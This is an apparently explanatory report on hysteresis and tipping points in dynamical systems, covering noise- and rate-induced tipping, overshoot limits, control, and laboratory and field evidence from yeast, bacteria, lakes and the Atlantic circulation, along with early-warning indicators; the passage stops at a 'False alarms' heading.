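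Partial repair affects a stock that never decays differently from a state held in place by feedback. Removing a third of the stock lowers it permanently. In the murky lake with c = 2 and no inflow, x is 1.84 and the basin boundary is at 1. If a clean-up lowers x only to 1.1, recycling brings it back to 1.84, but if it lowers x to 0.9, the lake clears by itself. Scheffer and colleagues report that temporarily removing much of the fish has worked as such a "shock therapy" in whole-lake experiments, provided the nutrient level was not too high. The fish keep the water murky by stirring up sediment and eating the animals that graze on algae.

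### Lock-in in economics

Grindrod argues that hysteresis returned to economics under another name, through Brian Arthur's work on increasing returns in the late 1980s. In Arthur's account, two technologies compete, and each becomes more attractive as more people use it. Early adoption is random, and the feedback magnifies a small lead until one technology dominates. That technology then stays dominant even if the original conditions are restored.

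The cubic can represent this if x is the lead of one technology over the other, k is the strength of the network effects and h is any difference in quality. With h = 0 and k = 1, a market that starts near x = 0 ends at 1 or −1 depending on small early accidents. If it ends at −1, the losing technology displaces the winner only if its quality advantage h rises above 0.385.

Grindrod calls the two theories structurally close, but they differ in what moves the system. In catastrophe theory a parameter slowly crosses a fold, whereas in Arthur's account chance determines the basin at the outset and the parameter need not move. Lock-in is therefore evidence for two stable states, but it does not show where the folds are. Around the same time, macroeconomists began to use "hysteresis" for temporary shocks with lasting effects on unemployment. Lasting effects are weaker evidence for two stable states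 than lock-in is, because a stock that decays slowly or never decays also produces them.

### Lag and true hysteresis

The physicist James Ewing coined the word "hysteresis" in an 1885 paper on magnetism, from a Greek verb meaning to lag behind. Morris's quotation from the paper shows that Ewing already knew this lag differed from an ordinary delay, because the speed at which he changed the load on a wire made no noticeable difference and the effect did not fade when he held the load constant.

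An ordinary delay can still produce a loop that looks like hysteresis. Take dx/dt = h − x, which has one equilibrium, x = h, for every h. If h moves at a steady speed ε, x lags behind it by ε, so a single sweep up and down traces two paths 2ε apart on a graph of x against h. But the gap shrinks in proportion to the speed, from 0.2 at ε = 0.1 to 0.02 at ε = 0.01, and the loop collapses onto a line as ε approaches zero.

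In the cubic with k = 1, slower sweeps also narrow the loop, because the system overshoots each fold by less. The formula for a slow ramp gives a loop width of about 0.95 at ε = 0.01, 0.81 at ε = 0.001 and 0.78 at ε = 0.0001. The width approaches 0.77 but never falls below it, because the lower branch ends at one fold and the upper branch at the other, however slowly h changes. *Memory Effects and Scaling Laws in Slowly Driven Systems* derives the same contrast for the loop's area, which goes to zero without folds but approaches a positive limit with two. The excess above that limit shrinks as ε^(2/3).

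Hankel and Tziperman (2022), in *An approach for projecting the timing of abrupt winter Arctic sea ice loss*, show that a loop in a single sweep does not prove bistability. They swept this cubic up and down with k set to 5, 1 and 0, then did the same with a simple model of Arctic sea ice, adjusting its feedback by changing how much sunlight ice and water reflect. Fast sweeps produced similar loops in all the versions, including those with no bistability. They also describe a 2013 experiment in which researchers found an apparent loop in a full climate model, then held carbon dioxide constant at two levels where the model seemed to have two states. At each level, the ice settled at a single value.

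The direct test for bistability is to hold the parameter still, but repeating this at many values takes too much computing time in a large climate model. Hankel and Tziperman instead changed the parameter in their sea-ice model at 18 different speeds, recorded the values at which the ice disappeared and returned, and extrapolated both to infinitely slow change. The two values stayed apart in the versions of the model with true bistability and converged in the version without it.

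Random disturbances can close even a true loop if the sweep is slow enough. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling laws for dynamical-thermal hysteresis*, measured loops in five magnetic alloys while reversing the field at frequencies from 50 to 3,000 hertz. In the faster sweeps, the loop's area in excess of its slow-sweep limit followed the two-thirds power of the speed. In the slower ones it followed the one-third power, because thermal fluctuations had time to push the material over the barrier before it reached the fold. The limiting area was extrapolated, as the equipment could not sweep slowly enough to reach it. Morris notes that the magnetization of some materials can approach a single curve, with no loop, if the field changes slowly enough. A useful sweep of a noisy system is therefore slow compared with recovery from small disturbances but fast compared with the time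 noise takes to carry the system from one state to the other.

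## Can a system tip before the threshold, or cross it and recover?

The example lake changes state at the fold, a seed supply of 0.631, only if the supply changes slowly and stays high for long enough, and nothing else disturbs the plants. Ashwin and colleagues distinguish tipping caused by a bifurcation, by noise and by the speed at which a parameter changes. Noise or a fast parameter change can push a system out of a state that is still stable. A system can also pass a fold and recover if the parameter moves back soon enough.

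### Noise and the height of the ridge

Suppose that small random pushes act on the normal form dx/dt = r + x² while r is negative. Let D measure their strength, so that in one time unit they would spread x by about √(2D) if nothing pulled it back. Most pushes die out, but occasionally a run of them in the same direction carries the state over the ridge. How often this happens depends mainly on the ridge's height above the valley. The gap between the two is 2√|r| wide, and the pull back towards the valley, averaged across the gap, is two-thirds of |r|. Multiplying them gives the height of the barrier:

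(4/3)|r|^(3/2)

In 1940, the physicist Hendrik Kramers derived a formula for the rate of escape over such a barrier. For the normal form, it gives an average wait of about

(π/√|r|) × exp(4|r|^(3/2)/(3D))

and the escape rate is one over this. The formula is accurate if the barrier is several times larger than D. With D = 0.03, two distances from the fold compare as follows.

| | r = −0.5 | r = −0.25 |
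|---|---|---|
| Distance to the basin boundary | 1.41 | 1 |
| Height of the barrier | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Recovery time | 0.71 | 1 |
| Average wait before tipping | 30 million | 1,600 |

Halving the distance to the fold lengthens the recovery time by only 41 per cent but shortens the average wait about 18,000-fold. Stronger noise also shortens the wait greatly. If D doubles to 0.06 while r stays at −0.5, the average wait falls from 30 million time units to about 11,500.

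Individual waits vary widely around the average, and the chance of tipping does not depend on how long the system has already gone without tipping. At r = −0.25 and D = 0.03, the chance of tipping within the next 100 time units is always about 6 per cent. Ashwin and colleagues describe a calculation of this kind by Sutera, who added noise to a simple model of the Earth's heat balance. The model switched between its warm and cold states about every 100,000 years on average, which matches the climate record. But random escapes do not explain why the real transitions recur so regularly.

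### A single large shock

In the limiting case, a single push carries the system across the whole gap, as when the storm tears out the lake's plants. Whether the system tips then depends only on the size of the push, not on how long one waits. At r = −0.25, the push must exceed 1.

A short pulse in the parameter has the same effect as a push on the state. If r starts at −0.25 and rises by 20 for a tenth of a time unit, x moves by about 2 and the system tips, even though r then returns to −0.25. If low and high use of AI were both stable, a temporary price cut might lock in high use in the same way.

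Between the valley and the ridge, the system's dynamics always pull it back toward the valley. A pulse therefore cannot tip the system if its strength multiplied by its duration is less than the distance from the valley to the ridge, whether the pulse is short and strong or long and weak.

### A stable state that moves too fast

Wieczorek (2013), in *Rate‑Induced Tipping Points*, points out that some systems have no critical level of outside conditions, only a critical rate of change. Ashwin and colleagues give a model that shows how this can happen. With its constant set to 1, it is

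dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1, dλ/dt = v

For any fixed λ, the system has a stable equilibrium at −1 − λ and an unstable one at 1 − λ. As λ rises, both move downwards at speed v. They stay 2 units apart, and the recovery rate near the stable one is always 2, so no bifurcation occurs.

To see whether the state keeps up, we can measure its position from the moving midpoint between the equilibria. With y = x + λ, the model becomes

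dy/dt = y² − 1 + v

This is the normal form again, with v − 1 in place of r. If v is below 1, the state settles at a fixed distance behind its equilibrium (0.5 at v = 0.75). If v is above 1, the state falls further and further behind until the basin boundary overtakes it. The critical speed is 1 because that is the fastest the state can move towards its equilibrium, which happens halfway between the equilibrium and the basin boundary. The rule from the first section, that the lag equals the speed divided by the recovery rate, would give a critical speed of 4, but it fails here because the pull towards the equilibrium weakens beyond the halfway point.

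The equilibrium must also move far enough. A total shift of less than 2 leaves the state inside its basin at any speed. At v = 2, the equilibrium has to keep moving for 1.57 time units, a shift of 3.14. A disturbance that pushes the state closer to the boundary beforehand lowers the critical speed. If the state starts at y = 0.5, for example, the critical speed is 0.75 instead of 1.

Ashwin and colleagues also made the heat-balance model tip in this way, by changing how strongly the planet's reflectivity depends on temperature. Their change raised the stable temperature from about 292 to 303 kelvin and the basin boundary from 281 to 294, so the boundary ended up above the original stable temperature. When the middle 80 per cent of the change took 24.4 years, the planet warmed fast enough to stay above the boundary, but when it took 23.1 years, the planet fell below the boundary and its temperature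 collapsed.

### The compost bomb

Peat may be a physical example. *Excitability in ramped systems* (Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues, 2010) analyses a model of peat soil in which microbes break down dead plants and release heat. At equilibrium, the microbes consume carbon as fast as plant litter supplies it, so they release the same amount of heat in any climate. In the model, this heat keeps the soil about 8 °C warmer than the air. Each 10 °C of warming makes decomposition 2.5 times as fast, so warmer soil holds less carbon at equilibrium.

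If the air warms slowly, the carbon store shrinks as the soil warms, and the release of heat hardly changes. But the store takes decades to adjust, while the soil's temperature takes about half a year. If the air warms quickly, faster-working microbes consume a store that built up in the colder climate. The extra heat speeds them up further, causing runaway warming of the soil. Starting with air at 0 °C, this happens when warming exceeds about 0.08 °C a year. If the air starts 10 °C colder, the formula gives a critical rate of only about 0.03 °C a year, because cold soil holds more carbon and adjusts more slowly. Yet the model has a single, stable equilibrium for every fixed air temperature.

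The original model lets the soil become unrealistically hot. O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek (2022), in *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires*, corrected this by making the microbes die off at high temperatures. In their simulations, based on weather data from Siberia, a single summer heatwave could move the soil into a hot state that lasted more than a decade and burned most of its carbon. The soil then cooled suddenly and took over a century to return to its old state. When the climate instead warmed by 4 °C over 200 years, the soil also jumped to the hot state, after the first 1.1 °C of warming.

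The hot state is temporary, so no true basin boundary separates it from the cool one, but the division is still extremely sharp. In two simulations whose starting carbon levels agreed to 18 digits, one cooled directly and the other passed through the hot state first. O'Sullivan and colleagues propose that this instability causes "zombie fires", which smoulder underground through the winter and re-emerge in spring. Researchers generally attribute these to surface wildfires, and the simulations show only that the instability could cause them.

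*The compost bomb instability in the continuum limit* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2021) models heat spreading through a column of soil instead of treating the soil as a single layer. The runaway still occurs, and with less warming than in the single-layer model. The model leaves out soil moisture and holds the carbon store fixed, which is reasonable over a few months. With a fixed store, the soil has an ordinary threshold in air temperature, beyond which it has no equilibrium. Over centuries the store adjusts and that threshold disappears. Whether the compost bomb counts as rate-induced therefore depends on whether we treat soil carbon as a parameter or as part of the system.

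### Crossing the fold and coming back

The slow passage just beyond a fold leaves time for the parameter to return. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how long an overshoot can last. Suppose that r in the normal form rises above zero and falls back along a parabola, with a peak of R and a total time T above zero. The system recovers if

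R·T² < 4

An overshoot that peaks at 0.01 can last 20 time units without tipping the system. One that peaks four times as high, at 0.04, can last half as long, or 10 time units.

The limit comes from a path that lies exactly between recovery and escape. With the peak at time zero, the parabola is r = R − (4R/T²)t². Trying a straight line, x = ct, in the normal form gives

c = R − (4R/T²)t² + c²t²

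This holds at all times only if c = R and c² = 4R/T², which together give R·T² = 4. The line follows the stable equilibrium long before the peak and the unstable one long after it. If the overshoot is any smaller or shorter, the state returns to the stable side.

On this borderline path, x is 0.1 when an overshoot of R = 0.01 ends. The basin boundary reappears at x = 0, so the state is on the wrong side of it. A system close to the limit recovers only because r keeps falling, which moves the boundary past the state. If r stopped at the threshold, the system would still tip.

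For other systems, the 4 becomes 16/d, where d is the squared recovery rate divided by the distance to the fold, measured close to the fold. If the example lake starts bare, a seed supply that peaks at 0.64 can stay above 0.631 for about 13 years without filling it with plants.

Ritchie and colleagues applied the law to a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. Warm land draws in moist air from the ocean, the moisture falls as rain, and the heat this releases strengthens the wind. This loop fails if the region reflects too much sunlight, for example because of haze. The region now reflects a fraction of about 0.47, and the model's fold is at 0.53. An overshoot that peaks 0.005 above the fold can last about 30 years without the loop failing, and one that peaks 0.02 above it can last about 15. Ritchie and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration, not as policy guidance.

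### Where the inverse-square law fails

The law assumes a small, slow overshoot, and it overestimates how long larger ones can last without tipping the system. In the monsoon model, it gives a limit of 13.6 years for a peak 0.027 above the fold, but simulations give 12.7. The error is much larger for brief, extreme overshoots. The law allows a peak of R = 100 to last 0.2 time units, but in a system that starts at r = −0.25, such a pulse would move x by about 13, when a shift of 1 is enough to tip it. Overshoots like this act as shocks, so tipping depends roughly on R·T, not R·T².

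Noise also makes the law unreliable unless D is much smaller than R^(3/2), which is 0.001 for R = 0.01. With D = 0.03, noise would tip a system held exactly at the fold in about 16 time units on average. An overshoot of R = 0.01 that lasts 20 units keeps r within 0.1 of the fold for 66 units, so the system would probably tip. Ritchie and colleagues show that a noisy system can tip even if the parameter turns back before reaching the fold. Even weak noise makes tipping almost certain if the excursion is slow enough, because the system spends so long near the fold.

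### The cheapest rescue

Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk (2026), in *Optimal Control of Nonautonomous Saddle Node Bifurcations*, consider someone who can push back. In the report's notation, their equation is

dx/dt = r + a(t) − u(t) + x²

Here r is negative and constant, a(t) is an outside push that would tip the system, and u(t) is the controller's response. The control effort is the sum of u² over time, so a short, strong response takes more effort than a long, weak one with the same total effect.

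They prove that, for a system that starts on the stable side, each pattern of pushes that can cause tipping has a single critical speed. The system recovers if the pattern plays out faster than this and tips if it plays out more slowly. They also prove that the cheapest successful response leaves the system exactly on the border between tipping and recovery. If the system recovered with room to spare, the controller could have saved money by pushing slightly less. The equation contains no noise, but in a real system the slightest disturbance or error in the model could make that response fail.

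Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk also give a response that always works if the outside push never changes direction. The controller cancels the push completely while it is weak, and reduces it by a fixed amount when it is strong. That amount is chosen so that the total remaining push equals the state's distance from the basin boundary, which is the same guarantee used for shocks. In four test cases, this response took between about 1 per cent more control effort than the numerical optimum and more than two and a half times as much. It did best against short, sharp pushes. Computing it took less than a thousandth of a second, compared with 1.4 to 58 seconds for the optimum, so a controller could recalculate it often as conditions change.

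Both results assume that the controller knows the entire future course of the push and acts before the state crosses the basin boundary that would exist without the push. Cancelling the push is enough to prevent tipping until the state crosses that boundary. After that, the controller must move the parameter back past its starting value.

### From a threshold to a safety limit

Changing a parameter faster can make tipping less likely or more likely, because it gives the system less time to tip during an overshoot but also less time to follow a moving equilibrium. Ashwin and colleagues sketch a system that tips at a fold when the parameter changes slowly, tips because it can't keep up with the equilibrium when the parameter changes very fast, and doesn't tip at speeds in between. To judge whether a planned change is safe, we therefore need to know the speed of the change, the time spent beyond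 the threshold and the strength of the noise, as well as the threshold itself.

Even when the parameter is constant, noise affects how close to the fold it can safely be. Suppose the acceptable risk of tipping is 1 in 1,000 over 100 time units. In the normal form, where the fold is at r = 0, Kramers's formula gives a highest acceptable r of about −0.37 for D = 0.03 and about −0.075 for D = 0.003.

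## Which real systems have been shown to behave this way?

The example lake has two stable states because its rule was designed to produce them. Nobody has such a rule for a real lake, so researchers must infer from its behaviour whether a second stable state exists. A sudden change is poor evidence, because a system with only one stable state can also change suddenly, as the steep S-shaped response in the first section shows. Ecologists often cited abrupt shifts in the North Pacific as jumps between stable states, but longer records suggest that the shifts belong to a regular cycle (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005, *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*). Finding a self-reinforcing feedback isn't enough either, because other feedbacks in the same system may outweigh it.

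### Tests for a second stable state

The most direct test is to sweep the control parameter slowly up and then down, as in the third section, and see whether the jumps occur at different values. The sweep must be slow enough to rule out an ordinary delay, and it must continue some way past each threshold, because the state hardly moves at the fold itself.

Another test holds the parameter fixed and starts copies of the system from different states. The copies all converge if there is only one stable equilibrium and separate into two groups if there are two. Separation shows bistability at that parameter value, but not that either state would vanish at another value, so finding a fold takes a series of such tests. Convergence may mean only that the parameter was outside the bistable range or that every copy started in the same basin. Slow convergence can also look like two stable states, so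 Schröder and colleagues accepted a state as stable only if it outlasted the life span of the longest-lived species in the experiment.

Researchers can also disturb the system and see whether it returns. If the system has a second stable state, it recovers from disturbances below a critical size but not from larger ones. The disturbance must change the system's state without changing the conditions. If a storm tears out a lake's plants and also washes away the mud they grew in, the plants may fail to return even though the lake has only one stable state under the new conditions.

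A more demanding version uses several kinds of disturbance. *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation* describes an engineered gene switch that researchers disturbed in eight ways: weak and strong doses of salt, alcohol and the chemical IPTG, plus heat and glucose. A single basin boundary accounted for the share of cells that switched after each disturbance. As the researchers moved the control parameter towards the fold, this boundary moved closer to the stable state.

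### Yeast that shares its food

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, mapped a fold bifurcation in populations of baker's yeast. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside the cell, so each one feeds partly on sugar its neighbours have broken down. As a result, growth per cell is about 40 per cent faster at intermediate densities than at low ones.

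Every day, the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh medium and discarded the rest, which has the same effect as a death rate. The control parameter was the dilution factor. At a factor of 750, one cell in 750 is kept, so the population must double about nine and a half times a day to maintain its density.

The researchers started populations at a wide range of densities at each of eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, the populations always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, populations that started above a critical density settled at a stable density, and those that started below it died out. As the dilution factor increased, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until the two met at a fold. At higher dilution factors, every population collapsed. Among replicates that started near the critical density, some survived and others died out, as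 we would expect near an unstable equilibrium.

Dai and colleagues also exposed settled populations to a day of high salt, at dilution factors from 250 to 825. Those at the lower factors recovered, but those at the higher ones died out, although the fold was still well ahead. (They measured fluctuations and recovery times too, to see whether these give warning of the fold.)

The position of the fold is less certain than its existence. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* describes a later yeast experiment in which populations were stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 but died out at 1,600. A model fitted to the data put the fold at about 1,505. Near the fold, populations settle so slowly and fluctuate so much that it takes a long time to tell survival from gradual decline.

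Zero cells is an equilibrium at every dilution factor, so it cannot disappear in a second fold when the dilution factor is lowered again. Instead, it becomes unstable somewhere between 250 and 500. A few cells can then start a new population, but someone has to add them.

### Switches in bacteria and frog eggs

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has a genetic switch that turns both on and off abruptly. A repressor blocks the genes its cells need to make large amounts of a protein that imports lactose. Lactose or a similar molecule inside the cell disables the repressor, so the cell makes more of the protein and imports more of the molecule.

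In *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli* (2004), Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues used TMG, a molecule that *E. coli* cells import but cannot digest. They gave the cells a gene that makes them glow green when the switch is on. They prepared cells with the switch fully on or fully off, grew them for 20 hours at various fixed concentrations of TMG, and measured about 1,000 cells from each population.

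Cells that began with the switch off turned it on only above 30 micromolar TMG, while cells that began with it on turned it off only below 3 micromolar. Between these concentrations, the state depended on the cell's history, and cells with the switch on glowed over a hundred times as brightly as the others. Adding glucose moved this bistable range to higher concentrations. The thresholds probably depend on the 20-hour wait, because random fluctuations make some cells switch early. With a longer wait, the two thresholds might have been closer together.

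Near each threshold, some cells had switched and others had not. The population's average brightness therefore changed smoothly, even though no cell had an intermediate brightness. Someone who measured only the average would have concluded that the response was gradual.

Ozbudak and colleagues then weakened the feedback by giving the cells extra pieces of DNA that bind the repressor, leaving less of it to block the genes. In normal cells, the genes are 170 times as active without repression as with it. With about four extra pieces per cell, this ratio fell to 50, and the cells still jumped. With about 25, it fell to 5, and each cell's brightness increased gradually with TMG. The model had predicted that the jump would disappear below a ratio of 9. Weakening the feedback had taken the cells across the cusp described in the third section, where the hysteresis loop disappears because the feedback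 is too weak. This result is also good evidence that the feedback causes the jump.

Research on frog eggs shows why measuring both thresholds matters. A cell enters mitosis, the stage in which it separates its chromosomes, after a protein called cyclin builds up. Cyclin activates an enzyme, which then disables its own inhibitors and activates its own activator. Earlier experiments had found one cyclin threshold for entering mitosis and another for leaving it, but had not compared the two in the same mitosis. Their results also fit a rival model without hysteresis, in which the enzyme switches on and off at the same cyclin level and a delayed breakdown of cyclin drives the cycle.

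Sha, Moore and colleagues tested the competing models in *Hysteresis drives cell-cycle transitions in Xenopus laevis egg extracts* (2003). They stopped egg extracts from making their own cyclin and added fixed amounts of a form that does not break down. Extracts entered mitosis only above a threshold between 32 and 40 nanomolar, while those already in mitosis left it only below a threshold between 16 and 24 nanomolar. At 24 and 32 nanomolar, the extracts stayed in whichever state they had started in.

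The comparison had a possible flaw because Sha and colleagues stopped protein production an hour later in the extracts that were leaving mitosis, and another protein that promotes mitosis might have built up during that hour. When they repeated the test and stopped production at the same time in both groups, the thresholds still differed by a factor of two to three. They also found that the enzyme became active much more slowly when cyclin was just above the entry threshold, as we would expect just beyond a fold. Ferrell Lab's *Bistable Switches and Cell Cycle Oscillations* describes separate experiments by Joe Pomerening that found the same switch.

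### A lake that lost its plants and regained them

Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. One of the clearer field cases is Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, where phosphorus rose and later fell. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) reports that the lake lost its plants in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and that they returned only when it was below 0.10. If the lake had simply responded steeply to phosphorus, the plants should have returned near 0.20.

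However, this is only one sweep of one lake. Algae and mud in the lake also affect the phosphorus in the water, so phosphorus is not strictly a control parameter. Slow changes in the mud could delay recovery and make the loop look wider than it is. Other conditions may have changed too. Ibelings and colleagues think the present clear state depends heavily on stoneworts (plant-like algae) and zebra mussels, which filter the water. If mussels were more common during the recovery than before the collapse, they would have helped the plants return at a higher phosphorus level, making the loop look narrower. Ibelings and colleagues believe they identified the main causes of the hysteresis, but accept that field data alone cannot formally prove them.

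Deliberately shocking a whole lake, for example by removing its fish, could provide stronger evidence. Schröder and colleagues found only two whole-lake experiments that fitted their test designs. One showed no second stable state, and the other was inconclusive.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

In the North Atlantic, cold, salty surface water becomes dense enough to sink, and warm, salty water flows north to replace it. Rain, rivers and melting ice make the northern water fresher and therefore lighter, but the current counteracts this by bringing in salt. If the current weakens, it brings less salt, so the northern water becomes fresher and the current weakens further.

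Abrams and colleagues illustrate a fold in this circulation with a model by the oceanographer Henry Stommel. If we hold the temperature difference between north and south fixed, a simplified form of the model is

ds/dt = F − s|1 − s|

Here s is how much fresher the north is than the south, scaled so that at s = 1 the effect of the freshness on density cancels the effect of the cold. The strength of the current is 1 − s, and F is the supply of fresh water to the north. The last term is the rate at which the current, flowing in either direction, reduces the difference in freshness.

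At F = 0.2, the model has two stable equilibria: a northward current of 0.72 and a weak reversed current of 0.17. Raising F to 0.25 weakens the northward current to 0.5. At that point, its equilibrium vanishes at a fold and the current reverses. The northward current returns only if F falls below zero, meaning the north loses more fresh water than it receives.

This loop comes from a model that treats the ocean as two well-mixed boxes. Far more detailed ocean models can also produce a loop when modellers slowly add fresh water and then remove it. But the deep ocean takes centuries or longer to adjust, so part of such a loop may be there only because the ocean lags behind the change in fresh water. To find out, modellers have to make the change even more slowly or hold the fresh water constant, as with the sea-ice models in the third section.

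Nobody can do this with the real Atlantic, because there is only one and nobody controls its supply of fresh water. Ice and sediment records show that the climate has changed abruptly in the past, which is partly why researchers began looking for a second state of the circulation. But an abrupt change in such a record could come from a fold, a large shock or a rapid change in conditions. Like the Amazon's threshold, any critical amount of fresh water would also depend on other conditions, as Abrams and colleagues point out. The second stable state of today's circulation is therefore a result from models that no experiment has confirmed.

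### How common are such thresholds?

Schröder and colleagues searched for experiments that could directly reveal a second stable state and found 35. They also counted a fourth kind of test, in which identical replicates end up in different states by chance.

| Test | Second state found | No second state found | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping the parameter both ways | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disturbing the system | 3 | 5 | 7 |
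| Starting from different states | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Watching identical replicates | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The only conclusive sweep used baker's yeast. Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found a second stable state, but only three of the nine conclusive field experiments did. Schröder and colleagues suggest that variable conditions in the field may prevent a second stable state or just make it harder to detect. Field experiments also tend to involve long-lived organisms, so a conclusive test can take many years. These counts don't measure how common bistability is in nature, because researchers are more likely to test for it where they expect to find it.

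In 2020, a team of ecologists tried to avoid this problem by using data that others collected for different purposes. They combined 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 measured responses to pressures such as warming, fertilizer and fishing. In 23 of the meta-analyses, the response changed with the strength of the pressure. If many ecosystems had crossed thresholds, the responses should also have become more varied as the pressure increased, and might have formed two clusters. The variation changed significantly in only eight meta-analyses, and the pattern suggested a threshold in only three of these. None of the 36 showed two clusters.

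Other researchers replied that combining many ecosystems hides their thresholds. If lakes change state abruptly at phosphorus levels spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3 milligrams per litre, their average state changes almost in a straight line. The team's own simulations had shown that even moderate noise can hide thresholds. The team answered that it had never denied that thresholds exist. It objected that a list of known cases does not show how common thresholds are, because studies that find none are less likely to be published.

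The two groups also disagreed about what to do when nobody knows where a threshold is. The critics pointed to experiments in which people who knew a threshold might exist used a shared resource more cautiously. The team feared that official limits become targets, as has happened with fishing quotas, and that a focus on thresholds distracts from gradual damage.

The pooled data are weak evidence against a fold in any particular lake, because the method would probably miss one. But they don't support the assumption that ecosystems usually have a fold. For an untested system, a gradual response is at least as reasonable a starting assumption as a fold.

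### How spatial variation smooths a jump

Averaging can also hide jumps within a single system. Imagine a lake with 100 separate patches of vegetation, each following the cubic from the third section with its own constant c added:

dx/dt = h + c + x − x³

Suppose c ranges evenly from −0.3 in the deepest patch to 0.3 in the shallowest. Each patch jumps up when h + c passes 0.385. As h rises, the shallowest patch jumps first, at h = 0.085, and the deepest jumps last, at h = 0.685, so the lake's average increases in 100 small steps. As h falls, the deepest patch drops first, at h = −0.085, and the shallowest drops last, at h = −0.685.

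The average no longer makes a single large jump, but it still shows hysteresis. At h = 0, the patches are either all in the upper state or all in the lower one, depending on the lake's history. A gradual change in the average can therefore be just as hard to reverse as a sudden one.

Patches in a real lake exchange water, seeds and animals, which can weaken the hysteresis. When both states are present in the lake, the boundary between them can move. In the cubic, if neighbouring patches mix gradually, the upper state spreads where h + c is positive and the lower state spreads where it is negative. On a gently sloping lake bed, the boundary settles where h + c = 0. Changing h then moves the boundary gradually in either direction, with no jump and almost no hysteresis. Similarly, in lake models that include depth, plants disappear first from deeper water, and hysteresis may weaken or vanish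 if the bed is uneven enough.

Vegetation can also create its own spatial variation. In models of dry grassland, plants may form spots or bands that draw water from the bare ground between them. These patches can survive on less rain than continuous cover needs. If rainfall declines further, some patches die and leave more water for the rest, so plant cover may shrink in several small steps instead of collapsing all at once.

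### Why the laboratory cases are convincing

In the experiments with yeast, bacteria and egg extracts, the researchers already understood the feedback. They could set the control parameter to any value, start from either state, and compare many copies of the system. Jeff Gore, who led the yeast research, told MIT News that tipping points are a reasonable explanation for sudden changes in the wild, but very hard to prove there. For Lake Veluwe, researchers understand the main feedback and have seen phosphorus both rise and fall, but they have no replicate of the lake. For the Atlantic, they have identified a plausible feedback, but they can't control the parameter or compare replicates. Neural networks are closer to the yeast in this respect, because researchers can copy them and repeat their training under chosen conditions.

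## Can an approaching threshold be detected in advance?

As a system nears a fold, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Weather and other random events constantly disturb real systems, so this critical slowing down should show up in an ordinary record of the system's state, without an experiment. Researchers look for two signs of it, larger fluctuations and greater similarity between consecutive measurements.

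### What slowing down does to a record

Let λ be the recovery rate near a stable equilibrium, and let σ measure the strength of small random pushes (σ² is 2D in the notation of the fourth section). In a short time dt, the pushes add σ²dt to the variance of the state. Meanwhile, recovery shrinks every gap from the equilibrium by a fraction λdt, which shrinks the variance by a fraction 2λdt. The two effects balance when the variance is

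σ²/(2λ)

Now take two measurements a time Δt apart. By the second one, only a fraction e^(−λΔt) of the first gap remains, and the pushes in between are unrelated to that gap. The correlation between the measurements, known as the autocorrelation, is therefore

e^(−λΔt)

In the normal form dx/dt = r + x², the recovery rate is 2√(−r). With measurements one time unit apart, the two indicators change as follows.

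| r | Recovery rate λ | Variance, compared with r = −1 | Correlation between measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| −0.01 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 |

Most of the change happens near the fold. Three quarters of the way there, the variance has only doubled, and a noisy system may tip before it rises tenfold. With D = 0.03, a slowly drifting system would usually tip before its variance tripled.

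A doubling of the variance is also hard to establish, because a short record gives only a rough estimate of the variance. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) derives a formula for how long the record must be. If the ranges within two standard errors of each estimate must not overlap, the doubling in the table requires a record of about 60 time units, or 120 times the original recovery time. The baseline needs a record of similar length.

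### Tests in a lake and in the laboratory

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the indicators on a whole lake. Small fish dominated the lake at first. The researchers added 12 largemouth bass, which eat small fish, in July 2008, then 15 more in June 2009 and another 15 that July. With fewer small fish, the tiny animals that graze on algae should grow larger and graze more. A nearby lake that bass already dominated served as a reference. The researchers measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, in both lakes over three summers and calculated the indicators over a rolling 28-day window.

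In 2009 and the first half of 2010, variance was at times far higher in the treated lake than in the reference lake. The treated lake's estimated recovery rate fell close to zero, and its autocorrelation approached 1. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes were similar, so the signals had appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

The reference lake makes weather an unlikely explanation for the signals. But the food web was already reorganizing in 2009, when nearly 1,300 young bass joined the few dozen adults, so the signals may reflect a change already under way. The researchers did not know the mechanism of the shift, and they did not then remove the bass to test for hysteresis. The experiment therefore supports the indicators as signs of a large change, but gives little evidence on whether they can warn of a fold before the system crosses it.

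A laboratory test from 2012 comes closer to the theory. Ecologists grew cyanobacteria under increasingly strong light, which damages the cells. A dense population survives by shading itself, but it collapses beyond a critical light level. Over a wide range of conditions, the population recovered more slowly from small disturbances as the light approached that level, and its natural fluctuations became more autocorrelated. A separate experiment, *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, found two stable states in light-stressed cyanobacteria, so the evidence for a second state does not depend on the warning signs. Fluctuations in the yeast populations described in the previous section also grew larger and lasted longer near their fold.

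Even under laboratory conditions, chance variation kept the ecologists from predicting when the cyanobacteria would collapse. They suggested ranking systems from resilient to fragile by how slowly they recover from disturbance. In later work on tidal marshes, aerial photographs and transplanted vegetation both showed slower recovery where flooding was more severe. The researchers judged such direct measurements of recovery more powerful than variance or autocorrelation.

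### False alarms

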